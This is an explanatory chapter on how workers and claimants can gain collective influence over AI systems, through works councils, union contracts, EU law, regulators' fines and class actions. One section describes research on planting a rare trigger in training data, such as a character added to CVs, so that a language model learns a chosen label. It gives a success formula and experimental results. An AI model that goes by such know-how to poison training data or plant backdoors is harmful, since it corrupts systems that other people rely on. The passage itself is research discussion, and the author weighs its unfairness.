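An appeal can correct a software decision about one person, but it seldom changes the choices behind that decision, such as what the software records, what it rewards, and whether the organisation should use it at all. People who want to change those choices usually need the backing of others in the same position. Workers have the most experience of organising this way, and their employers increasingly give them AI systems they didn't ask for.

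### How many workers have to use these tools

Some employers use software to record what workers do and set their shifts. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, surveyed people of working age in every EU country in 2024 and 2025. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software automatically monitors the working hours of 37 per cent of workers, sets schedules for 24 per cent and allocates tasks to 21 per cent. Much of this software is probably simple, since the definition covers any program, with or without AI. People who find work through online platforms report closer surveillance. In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported that software monitored their screens.

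Other tools are assistants that staff must use to do their jobs, and estimates of how many Americans have to use one vary widely. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a September 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use AI. But when SurveyMonkey (2026) asked workers, only 6 per cent said their company required AI. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) also gives 6 per cent, while *3 in 10 Workers Say AI Has Increased Their Workload* (2026) gives 21 per cent.

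Part of the gap comes from counting firms instead of people. A firm of 1,000 that makes 50 programmers use a coding assistant counts as a firm with a mandate, though the other 950 staff are free to ignore AI. That can't explain the whole gap, because 24 per cent of the companies in the September survey required AI in every role. A company that sells AI software for writing CVs ran that survey, and its sample may have over-represented AI enthusiasts. The workers' answers are probably more accurate, so a formal mandate still seems to be the exception.

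### What refusing costs

Some employers with mandates penalise workers who refuse to comply. HRTech Edge reports that 65 per cent of firms with mandates offer reluctant staff training or coaching, but 36 per cent reassign them, 35 per cent block their promotion, 32 per cent reduce their responsibilities and 10 per cent fire them. These figures are shares of firms, so they don't measure a worker's risk of each penalty.

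In a survey of 918 employed Americans, 26 per cent admitted to avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team (Omni Calculator, 2026). These workers avoid the tool, but their employer does not learn that anything is wrong with it and may even count them as satisfied users.

A few workers have won open exemptions. American employers must accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so would cause undue hardship. *When Use of Artificial Intelligence Conflicts With Employees’ Sincerely Held Religious Beliefs*, an article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a software engineer who cited her Unitarian Universalist beliefs in June 2026 and got permission to write code by hand. The University of Kentucky exempted a Humanist administrator. An exemption covers only the person who gets it, and her colleagues are left with the same software. A religious exemption also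 doesn't help a call-centre worker who objects because the assistant gives customers wrong answers.

American workers often can't sue together either. According to The Standard's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, most have signed agreements that send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions. In July 2026, a group of 26 Meta employees asked a court to stop their dismissals, claiming that the company had used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. Judge William Orrick declined to order this immediately and observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Most forms of collective say aim to include the people affected, or their representatives, before such decisions are made.

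### From a hearing to a veto

Suppose a call centre with 400 staff plans to buy software that times their pauses, drafts their replies and sets their shifts. The staff might have any of five kinds of collective say.

| Form | What the employer must do | What happens if staff object |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Explain the plan and hear their representatives | It can go ahead |
| Access to data | Show them what the software records and decides | It can go ahead, but they can check its claims |
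| Bargaining | Negotiate with their union | It can go ahead, but they may strike |
| Co-determination | Reach an agreement before using the software | A neutral body settles the terms |
| Veto | Get their consent | The software stays off |

Access to data does little on its own, but it strengthens the other four. If representatives can show that people who took sick leave get twice as many late shifts as their colleagues, they have something specific to bargain over. Uber drivers have similarly pooled their data rights to complain to regulators.

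A veto gives staff the most power, but claimants also have an interest in the software. A program in Ines's welfare office might catch wrongful benefit suspensions and also record how long each caseworker spends on a file. If the caseworkers vetoed it, claimants would go on losing their rent money so that staff could avoid being timed. Under co-determination, a neutral chair could allow the error checks and forbid managers from using the timings.

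### How German works councils use co-determination

German employees can elect a works council to represent everyone at their workplace. *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung modernisieren*, a statement by the employers' association Südwesttextil, sets out the rule that matters most for software. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination when an employer introduces or uses technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have held that being capable of monitoring can be enough for equipment to fall under this rule, whatever the employer intends.

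The employer and the council try to negotiate a works agreement. If they fail, either can call a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and an impartial chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, and either side can challenge it in court. If the employer switches the software on without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a court to stop it.

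A case in Hesse shows what a council can get from this procedure. A company that stores and delivers online orders wanted to introduce its international group's IT system, hosted in the United States, but couldn't agree terms with its council. According to *Datenschutz und Leistungs- und Verhaltenskontrolle*, the board allowed the system but restricted performance monitoring to particular situations and required the company to tell the council whenever it carried out such monitoring. The council went to court for stronger data protection terms and lost in December 2024, because a council can't use this right to force an employer to bargain over duties that data protection law already fixes. The staff still got limits on monitoring that the employer might never have accepted if it had been free to decide alone.

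The right also depends on whether the software lets the employer monitor workers, however well or badly it does its job. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the company couldn't see what they typed. A council may therefore have no say under this rule over an assistant that drafts terrible replies, as long as it logs nothing.

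A more recent dispute arose from an AI-driven restructuring. A German company that reorganises on a large scale must negotiate with its council, but a conciliation board can impose only compensation for staff and can't decide whether the company reorganises. Albrecht (2026), in *LAG Köln*, reports a ruling by the Cologne labour appeal court that a board set up for such a restructuring can't also decide on the introduction and use of AI systems if one side objects. A council that wants binding limits on monitoring would presumably need a separate board. This keeps each board within its powers, but staff may have to negotiate over job losses before they know exactly what the software will do.

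Employers object that the rule now covers routine updates, because nearly all modern software can monitor somebody. In July 2026, Germany's governing coalition announced plans to simplify and speed up the introduction of software and AI. Südwesttextil wants the rule to apply only where an employer actually uses the equipment for more than trivial monitoring, and works councils to give a first reasoned opinion within two weeks.

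The complaint about updates is fair, and a council could address it with a standing agreement that exempts minor updates. Limiting the right to actual monitoring would be riskier, because an employer might collect timings to fix technical faults and start ranking staff by them a year later. The council would get its say only after the ranking had begun, and perhaps only if somebody noticed. Two weeks may also be too short to understand a complicated system, even though German law has made it easier since 2021 for councils to bring in an outside AI expert.

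### What the screenwriters won by striking

American unions have no such right to a neutral decision, so their say depends on how much a strike would hurt employers. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood's screenwriters, struck for 148 days, with AI as one of the main disputes. Under the contract that followed, studios could not require writers to use AI, though writers could use it with the studio's consent. Studios had to disclose whether material they gave a writer came from AI. They also couldn't treat AI's output as source material. Otherwise a studio could have generated a rough story, hired a writer to adapt it, and given her less credit and money than for an original script.

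The contract left open whether studios could train models on writers' scripts, and the guild only reserved its right to object. In a later agreement, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which also struck in 2023, won rules requiring studios to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica of her and to pay her for using it. Its 2025 video game agreement added a right to suspend consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing a striking actor's lines with her replica, and the union would lose much of its power to defend the other terms.

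Few workers are in as strong a bargaining position as screenwriters. Studios can't easily replace them, and nearly all of them belong to one union, while only about one American worker in ten belongs to any. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against software that records their computer use to train AI models. Meta has more than 70,000 employees and doesn't have to respond to the petition. In London, a Meta worker who had thought about quitting began recruiting colleagues to a union instead.

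### The Platform Work Directive in December 2026

Couriers and drivers have found it harder to organise, because they work alone and their contracts usually call them self-employed. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, people who work through an app are presumed to be employees if the company directs and controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must also provide a channel through which workers can talk to one another privately.

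Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) summarises the directive's rules on software. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing automated monitoring or decision systems or changing them substantially. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay reasonable costs for an expert to advise the representatives. This falls short of co-determination because the representatives can't stop the change. But the directive bans some practices outright, including firing by algorithm, monitoring private conversations and predicting who will join a union, so couriers don't have to bargain for those protections.

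National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) cites a count by the news site EUobserver that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. The Commission can take late governments to court, but in the meantime a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private platform.

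Meeting the deadline doesn't guarantee much protection either. dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) describes Estonia's July draft as a minimal version that left out the presumption of employment. Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, welcomed the draft because its drivers would remain independent service providers. It did entitle them to know how algorithms affected their pay and tasks, and to have a human involved in blocking their accounts. But the directive's consultation rights belong to representatives of workers with an employment relationship. If the final law resembled the draft, many Estonian drivers may have gained better individual rights but no collective ones.

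Workers seem to have had less say than platforms in the drafting. Kaire Holts, who researches platform work at Tallinn University of Technology, told ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that platforms had lobbied hard while workers' representatives were missing from the discussion. In the Czech Republic, a trade union researcher warned that the government could use the directive as a pretext to weaken other parts of employment law, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

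### Changing the software through its data

People without a union or a friendly legislature may still supply the data from which a company's software learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and colleagues worked out how much influence this could give them. In their model, a share α of the people in the training data agree to change their data according to a plan. The company then trains its software on everyone's data as usual.

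Workers can act together by planting a signal in the data a program learns from. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 freelancers on a job platform add the same unusual character to their CVs and list themselves as database experts. Only one other CV contains the character, so at least 50 of the 51 people who use it are labelled as database experts. A program that learns from this data will treat the character as a sign of database skill. Members of the group can then add it to later CVs and appear in searches for database work.

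If the company's program fits its data as well as possible, the plan's success rate *S* is at least

$$S\ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Here ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the signal, and Δ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly those CVs point to some other label. With 50 members in 10,000, α is 0.005. If ξ is 0.0001 and Δ is 1, the plan works at least 98 per cent of the time. If members chose a phrase that appears in 1 per cent of ordinary CVs, the formula would guarantee nothing. A small group can therefore succeed if it picks a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

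The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelance platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise skills. Collectives that made up well under 1 per cent of the data could get the model to assign their chosen skill to almost any CV that contained their signal. In a later study of music recommendations, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner found that fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could get a song recommended up to 40 times as often by choosing where to place it in their playlists.

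Groups that act on the same system can weaken each other. When Aditya Karan and colleagues (2025) tested two groups together, one group's success fell by as much as 75 per cent. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how compatible their aims are. A company can also weaken a group without meaning to if it uses differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's data has much effect. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) finds that this noise protects each member's privacy but also reduces the group's combined influence on the system.

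Free riding is also a problem. Couriers for the American delivery app DoorDash once urged each other to decline badly paid orders, because the app then offered them to other couriers for slightly more. Dorothee Sigg and colleagues modelled the campaign in 2024 and found that it always raised couriers' average earnings. But the couriers who took part gained only if the platform had few surplus workers. Otherwise, those who ignored the campaign picked up the better-paid orders while the participants waited. The researchers suggest that couriers organise in shifts, so that fewer compete for orders at once.

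Planting a signal would hardly work for Ines and the other claimants. The 50 freelancers chose their own label, but investigators decide which claims count as fraudulent. Claimants who altered their forms to confuse the score might also be making false statements, and could lose their benefits. Nor does a signal make software fairer, since 50 freelancers who know nothing about databases take work from people who do if they get to the top of the search results.

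### Why taking part often changes nothing

Consultation is much more common than stronger forms of collective say, and researchers have become sceptical of it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which developers use people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They argue that much participation is really work, such as labelling images for a model that someone else will own. Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that companies can co-opt participation. One of their better examples is a speech recognition project by Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, in which speakers recorded hundreds of hours of their language and the community kept control of the recordings.

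Organisations often involve workers and claimants too late. By the time the call centre's staff see a demonstration, the employer may have signed a three-year contract, and they can only suggest minor changes, such as a different colour for the warning light. They would have had far more influence if the employer had involved them while it was still deciding what problem to solve.

Participants may also lack power. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables from its fraud model but couldn't stop the experiment. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes supplying data from having "procedural standing", the ability to influence, contest or revise decisions about a system. It describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped to develop an AI model that draws inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed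 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers turned these judgements into training data by majority vote. The model improved, but participants had often declined to prefer either image, perhaps because a bench that invites one person to rest keeps another away. A model trained on majority votes to prefer one image of each pair can't learn that the same feature may affect people differently.

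Representatives may not speak for everyone the system affects. The claimants most likely to join an advisory council have free afternoons and some confidence with officials, so a seasonal farm worker will probably be missing. A union can have the same weakness, because a call centre's union speaks for the staff and not for the customers who get wrong answers from the AI assistant. An office could reserve seats for the groups its software flags most often, pay people to attend, and publish minority objections along with the council's advice.

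Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, explain why developers need to make room for disagreement while building a system. They distinguish between norms that software could in principle learn and norms that people have not yet agreed on. More data will show how often seasonal workers earn nothing in January, but it can't settle whether the office should treat irregular wages as grounds for suspicion, because that is a dispute about how to treat people. If the developers don't open that question to others, they will answer it themselves, perhaps without noticing.

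Dobbe and colleagues want channels through which the people affected can help set the criteria for design decisions. They separate decisions about what the system represents, what it optimises, and how people oversee it in use. In the call centre, staff could object to recording toilet breaks, then to rewarding short calls, and later to how supervisors use the results. Each objection needs someone who must answer it before the work continues. Dobbe and colleagues also argue that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety, not just a means to it. That goes too far for an office that owes people rent, because debate doesn't replace payment. But they are right to treat dissent as information about the system rather than as a delay.

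### What gives claimants' voices weight

Workers can stop working, but if claimants stopped claiming, the office would save money. Their collective voice needs some other source of force.

Claimants could complain together. Ines's office preferred the harsher cut-off of 70 when only a quarter of wrongly flagged people complained. If a claimants' group helped all of them complain, and each complaint cost the office €200, the office would gain €44,000 with a cut-off of 70 and €60,000 with a cut-off of 85. It would then prefer 85, and Ines would keep her rent money. The office would start to prefer 85 once about three-quarters of wrongly flagged people complained, but that share would be hard to reach because they may not know that software flagged them. The group would first need the office to notify everyone it flags.

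In the late 1960s, organisations of welfare recipients in New York City helped thousands of members claim special grants for furniture and winter clothing, which the rules allowed but few people had requested. The cost rose steeply, and in 1968 the authorities replaced the grants with a small flat payment. The claimants had forced the authorities to change the system, but they had no control over how it changed.

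Claimants can find allies among caseworkers, who have a union or a staff council and often dislike the same software, if only because they have to face the people it wrongly cuts off. A union could bargain for caseworkers' right to pay a claimant while her case is under review, so that she can still pay her rent and they can still use their judgement. But staff may trade that demand for higher wages, so claimants can't leave the matter to them.

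A legal right to be heard before a system is adopted would be more dependable. A city could require its welfare office, before signing a contract, to show a claimants' council the proposed threshold, the expected number of wrongly flagged people and the groups they belong to. If the claimants' council objected, the city's elected councillors would have to vote on the system in public after receiving the objection. Claimants still couldn't veto the software, but any councillor who voted for it would be on record as accepting 380 wrongful suspensions.

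## Enforcing the rules and compensating people

Notice, appeals and a collective say protect people only if the buyer of the AI system follows the rules that require them. If a welfare office hides its fraud scores, claimants can't punish it by going elsewhere, so it faces no penalty unless a regulator or a court imposes one.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a company cares only about money. A penalty will deter it from breaking a rule if the expected cost of the penalty is higher than what it saves by breaking the rule. If *S* is the saving, *F* the penalty, *p* the chance of having to pay it, *t* the number of years before payment and *r* the company's yearly discount rate, the penalty deters when

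$$\frac{pF}{(1+r)^t}>S$$

In an invented example, a delivery platform saves €8 million by letting software block couriers' accounts without the required human check. The fine is €50 million, but the platform has only a one-in-five chance of having to pay it, and would pay it seven years later. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the expected cost is €5.8 million. The platform therefore gains about €2 million by breaking the rule, even though the fine is more than six times the saving.

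| What changes | Expected cost of the penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €5.8 million | No |
| The fine rises to €70 million | €8.2 million | Yes |
| The chance of paying rises to 30 per cent | €8.8 million | Yes |
| Payment comes after two years | €8.6 million | Yes |
| The platform only has to hand back its €8 million saving | €0.9 million | No |

The last row matters for compensation. If the worst penalty is returning what it gained, a company loses nothing by breaking the rules, unless it is certain to be caught immediately.

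The formula leaves out bad publicity and the fact that some managers obey the law because it is the law. It also leaves out who receives the fine, which can deter other platforms without compensating a courier who was blocked.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In 2020, the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the case. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of €824,990,000.

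The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means and had told drivers too little about the automation. It also found that Uber had since stopped the violations.

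Reuters reports that one sign of fraud was an unnecessary detour that raised the fare. A driver who had gone around a closed road could have explained that to a person in a minute. But according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the decisions the AP penalised involved no human intervention.

Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could challenge a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber says it ended the practices years ago, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

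The count of 126 drivers covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. Dividing the fine among them gives about €6.5 million each, which sounds excessive, but it leaves out drivers from other years and everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP hasn't published a total. The fine also depends on the company's size, since a penalty that would ruin a local taxi firm might not trouble Uber. PPC Land's *dutch regulator fines uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

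Nobody has published how much Uber saved by not using human reviewers. If it suspended 100,000 accounts a year and each human check would have cost €20, it would have saved €8 million over four years. A fine of €825 million, even discounted at 8 per cent a year over the eight years from 2018 to 2026, would deter a company that thought it had more than a 2 per cent chance of paying it.

In 2018, a company might reasonably have thought its chance was lower than that. The GDPR had just come into force, and PPC Land cites figures showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Most of those cases were presumably minor, so a large platform facing an organised complaint ran a much higher risk. The fine will probably do more to deter other platforms, which can now see that the risk is real.

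The fine's deterrent effect will also depend on the appeal. Uber is still contesting two earlier fines that came from the same drivers' complaint, €10 million for giving drivers poor information and €290 million for transferring data to the United States. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

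None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation. A driver Uber deactivated in 2018 has waited eight years for a ruling that the company broke the law, and would still have to win a separate case to recover lost earnings.

### Whether rejected applicants can sue the vendor

The drivers at least dealt with the company that ran the software. A job applicant usually deals with an employer, and may never learn who built the program that rejected her. A lawsuit in California will help decide whether applicants can sue the vendor even though they were never its customers.

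Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. He says rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, so his case depends on whether Workday acted as the employers' agent.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let him pursue a disparate impact claim, which alleges that the software disadvantaged protected groups whatever Workday intended. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) quotes her reasoning that, on Mobley's account, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted it with a spreadsheet, whose maker is not responsible if an employer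 uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40.

Many products fall between these cases, because they rank applicants and leave the rejection to a recruiter. Chang argues that the vendor should count as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the ranking. This test is sensible, but applicants will struggle to meet it without the employer's records. The agreement between Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang takes it to be, because the regulators finished their rules and the lawyers drafted their latest complaint after Lin had ruled.

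In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, so the applicants don't first have to show that an employer is liable. Lin also held that the law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She struck a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the applicants had added it without permission.

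These rulings settle what the applicants may try to prove, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports the company's statement that its tools assess only job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

The next dispute is whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people over 40 join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. Law and the Workplace reports her reasoning that even if their qualifications differed, they shared the same injury, which was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. In September 2026, the applicants asked for a wider class covering race, sex, age and disability. Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports their argument that the case is too expensive and complex for individual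 lawsuits to be realistic.

They are probably right about the expense. If lawyers and statisticians cost $3 million, 15,000 people splitting the bill would each pay $200. Hardly anyone would spend $3 million alone over a few lost interviews. Without a group claim, Workday would almost certainly never pay, even if its software did discriminate.

Workday opposed the class in November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. It describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and that each customer decides which ones to switch on. It also says that most customers never used the feature that compares CVs with job advertisements (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*).

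That objection is serious because, in the pymetrics records, one vendor's models had an adverse impact in some positions and none in others. A single answer for all of Workday's customers could therefore be wrong for many applicants. But Lin could define narrower groups, such as applicants scored by the same feature for similar jobs. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

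Chang argues that the software industry could withstand this kind of liability, though vendors may disagree, because staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades without collapsing and contracts can divide the cost between vendor and employer. The comparison is imperfect, since a recruiter's prejudice affects a few clients while a fault in shared software can affect thousands. But only the vendor can correct such a fault for everyone at once. In Arkansas, the vendor paid none of the settlement over the home-care algorithm's cuts, so it had little financial reason to fix the algorithm.

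### Robodebt

When the offender is a government, taxpayers pay the penalty. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government claimed that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid welfare. The software used a fixed rule instead of machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

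Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed A$550 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming. The software spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, which put her earnings at A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and the government would demand A$5,850 that she did not owe.

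She then had to prove that the debt was wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. Previously, staff had used averaging more sparingly and had usually asked employers for the missing details. Much of the saving came from removing that work.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging in this way didn't fit the law, but the government went ahead. From late 2016, recipients collected their stories in a campaign called #NotMyDebt. In 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, which kept the question out of court, and it kept sending demands to other people. It did not reappoint Carney when his term ended that year.

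With support from Victoria Legal Aid, Madeleine Masterton and then Deanna Amato finally took the question to the Federal Court. The government cancelled Masterton's debt before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019 it conceded the case of Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. By then it had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

In 2020 the government agreed to repay what it had collected and to settle a class action. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. He found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, or about A$260 for each person pursued.

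A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts. The commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, which lawyers used to reopen the compensation claim. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Together, the two sums come to about A$1,350 per person.

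The refunds could hardly have deterred the government, because they only returned money it should never have taken. The compensation came too late to affect the people who approved the scheme. Ministers could count the expected savings in that year's budget, while a different government agreed to the 2025 payment. A rule requiring the department either to appeal against a ruling like Carney's or to apply it to everyone in the same position would have been a faster and cheaper safeguard. With such a rule, the demands might have stopped in 2017.

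### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act will give people such as Ines some of the protections that Robodebt's victims lacked. Public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that score individuals, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must state whom the system may harm, how staff will oversee it, and what people can do if it goes wrong. Buyers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one at work.

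The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it can apply even if a caseworker makes the final choice. Ines could therefore ask what part her score of 74 played in the suspension.

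The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will have little practical use until those duties start. As the National Law Review points out, the Uber case rested on the GDPR, which already applies.

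Even then, the Act will give Ines no compensation. She can complain to a regulator, which may fine a private company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover for failing to give notice. Each country decides whether its regulators can fine public authorities. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove in court that an AI system had caused harm. People can still claim damages under the GDPR or national law.

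In the United States, protection varies greatly by state. California's 2025 employment regulations extend the definition of an agent to anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through automated systems. In September 2026 the state added a law on firing decisions made by AI alone, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill. How much the new law helps a warehouse worker will depend on whether her manager investigates her case or simply confirms the software's recommendation. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

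Colorado weakened its AI law before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature delayed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops both duties but still requires notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, and a chance to correct data and ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it.

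A rule that depends on one enforcer does little if that enforcer misses most violations. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while his auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. If an employer faces a $150,000 penalty if caught, but the city catches only one violator in 17, the expected penalty is about $8,800. That employer would expect to save money by skipping a $20,000 audit.

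The federal government is also working against state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considers onerous. The order criticised Colorado's original Act by name. An executive order can't override a state law on its own. That takes Congress or a court, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules.

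In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private applicants can still bring them, as Mobley's case shows, but they need to know that software rejected them. Boursorama reports that experts think many applicants don't know this, which may be why so few have sued.

### Whether the duties cost more than they protect

Critics of these laws have a reasonable case. An impact assessment costs much the same for a good system as for a bad one, so careful buyers pay for checks that careless ones made necessary. Large vendors can spread the expense over thousands of customers, while small ones may leave the market, leaving buyers less choice. If a welfare office gives up on software because of the paperwork, claimants have to rely on caseworkers who may be less accurate. State laws with different definitions add to the work. European companies also complained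 that the technical standards for complying with the AI Act weren't ready, and it is hard to defend asking firms to meet standards that don't exist yet.

Some of the duties may also achieve little. For example, an office could complete an impact assessment without changing the threshold its AI system uses. By the end of 2024, American federal agencies had made more progress on these assessments than on appeals and opt-outs.

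Suppose Ines's office spends €30,000 on an assessment, or €3 for each of its 10,000 claimants. If each wrongful suspension does €2,000 of harm, the assessment pays for itself by preventing 15 of the 380. It would easily do that if it led the office to keep paying people while it investigates, but the money would be wasted if nothing changed. If the office reviews its claims once a year, about 500 more wrongful suspensions would happen during the EU's 16-month delay, although the new duties would have prevented only some of them.

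The same calculation can also support the critics. A bakery that hires three people a year should not have to spend €30,000 studying its CV software. But the vendor could test the software once for all its customers, and the bakery could tell applicants that it uses the software and read the CV of anyone who objects. Notice is cheap even for the bakery, and without it an applicant wouldn't know she had anything to complain about. The stronger duties are much easier to justify for an organisation that can stop someone's income.
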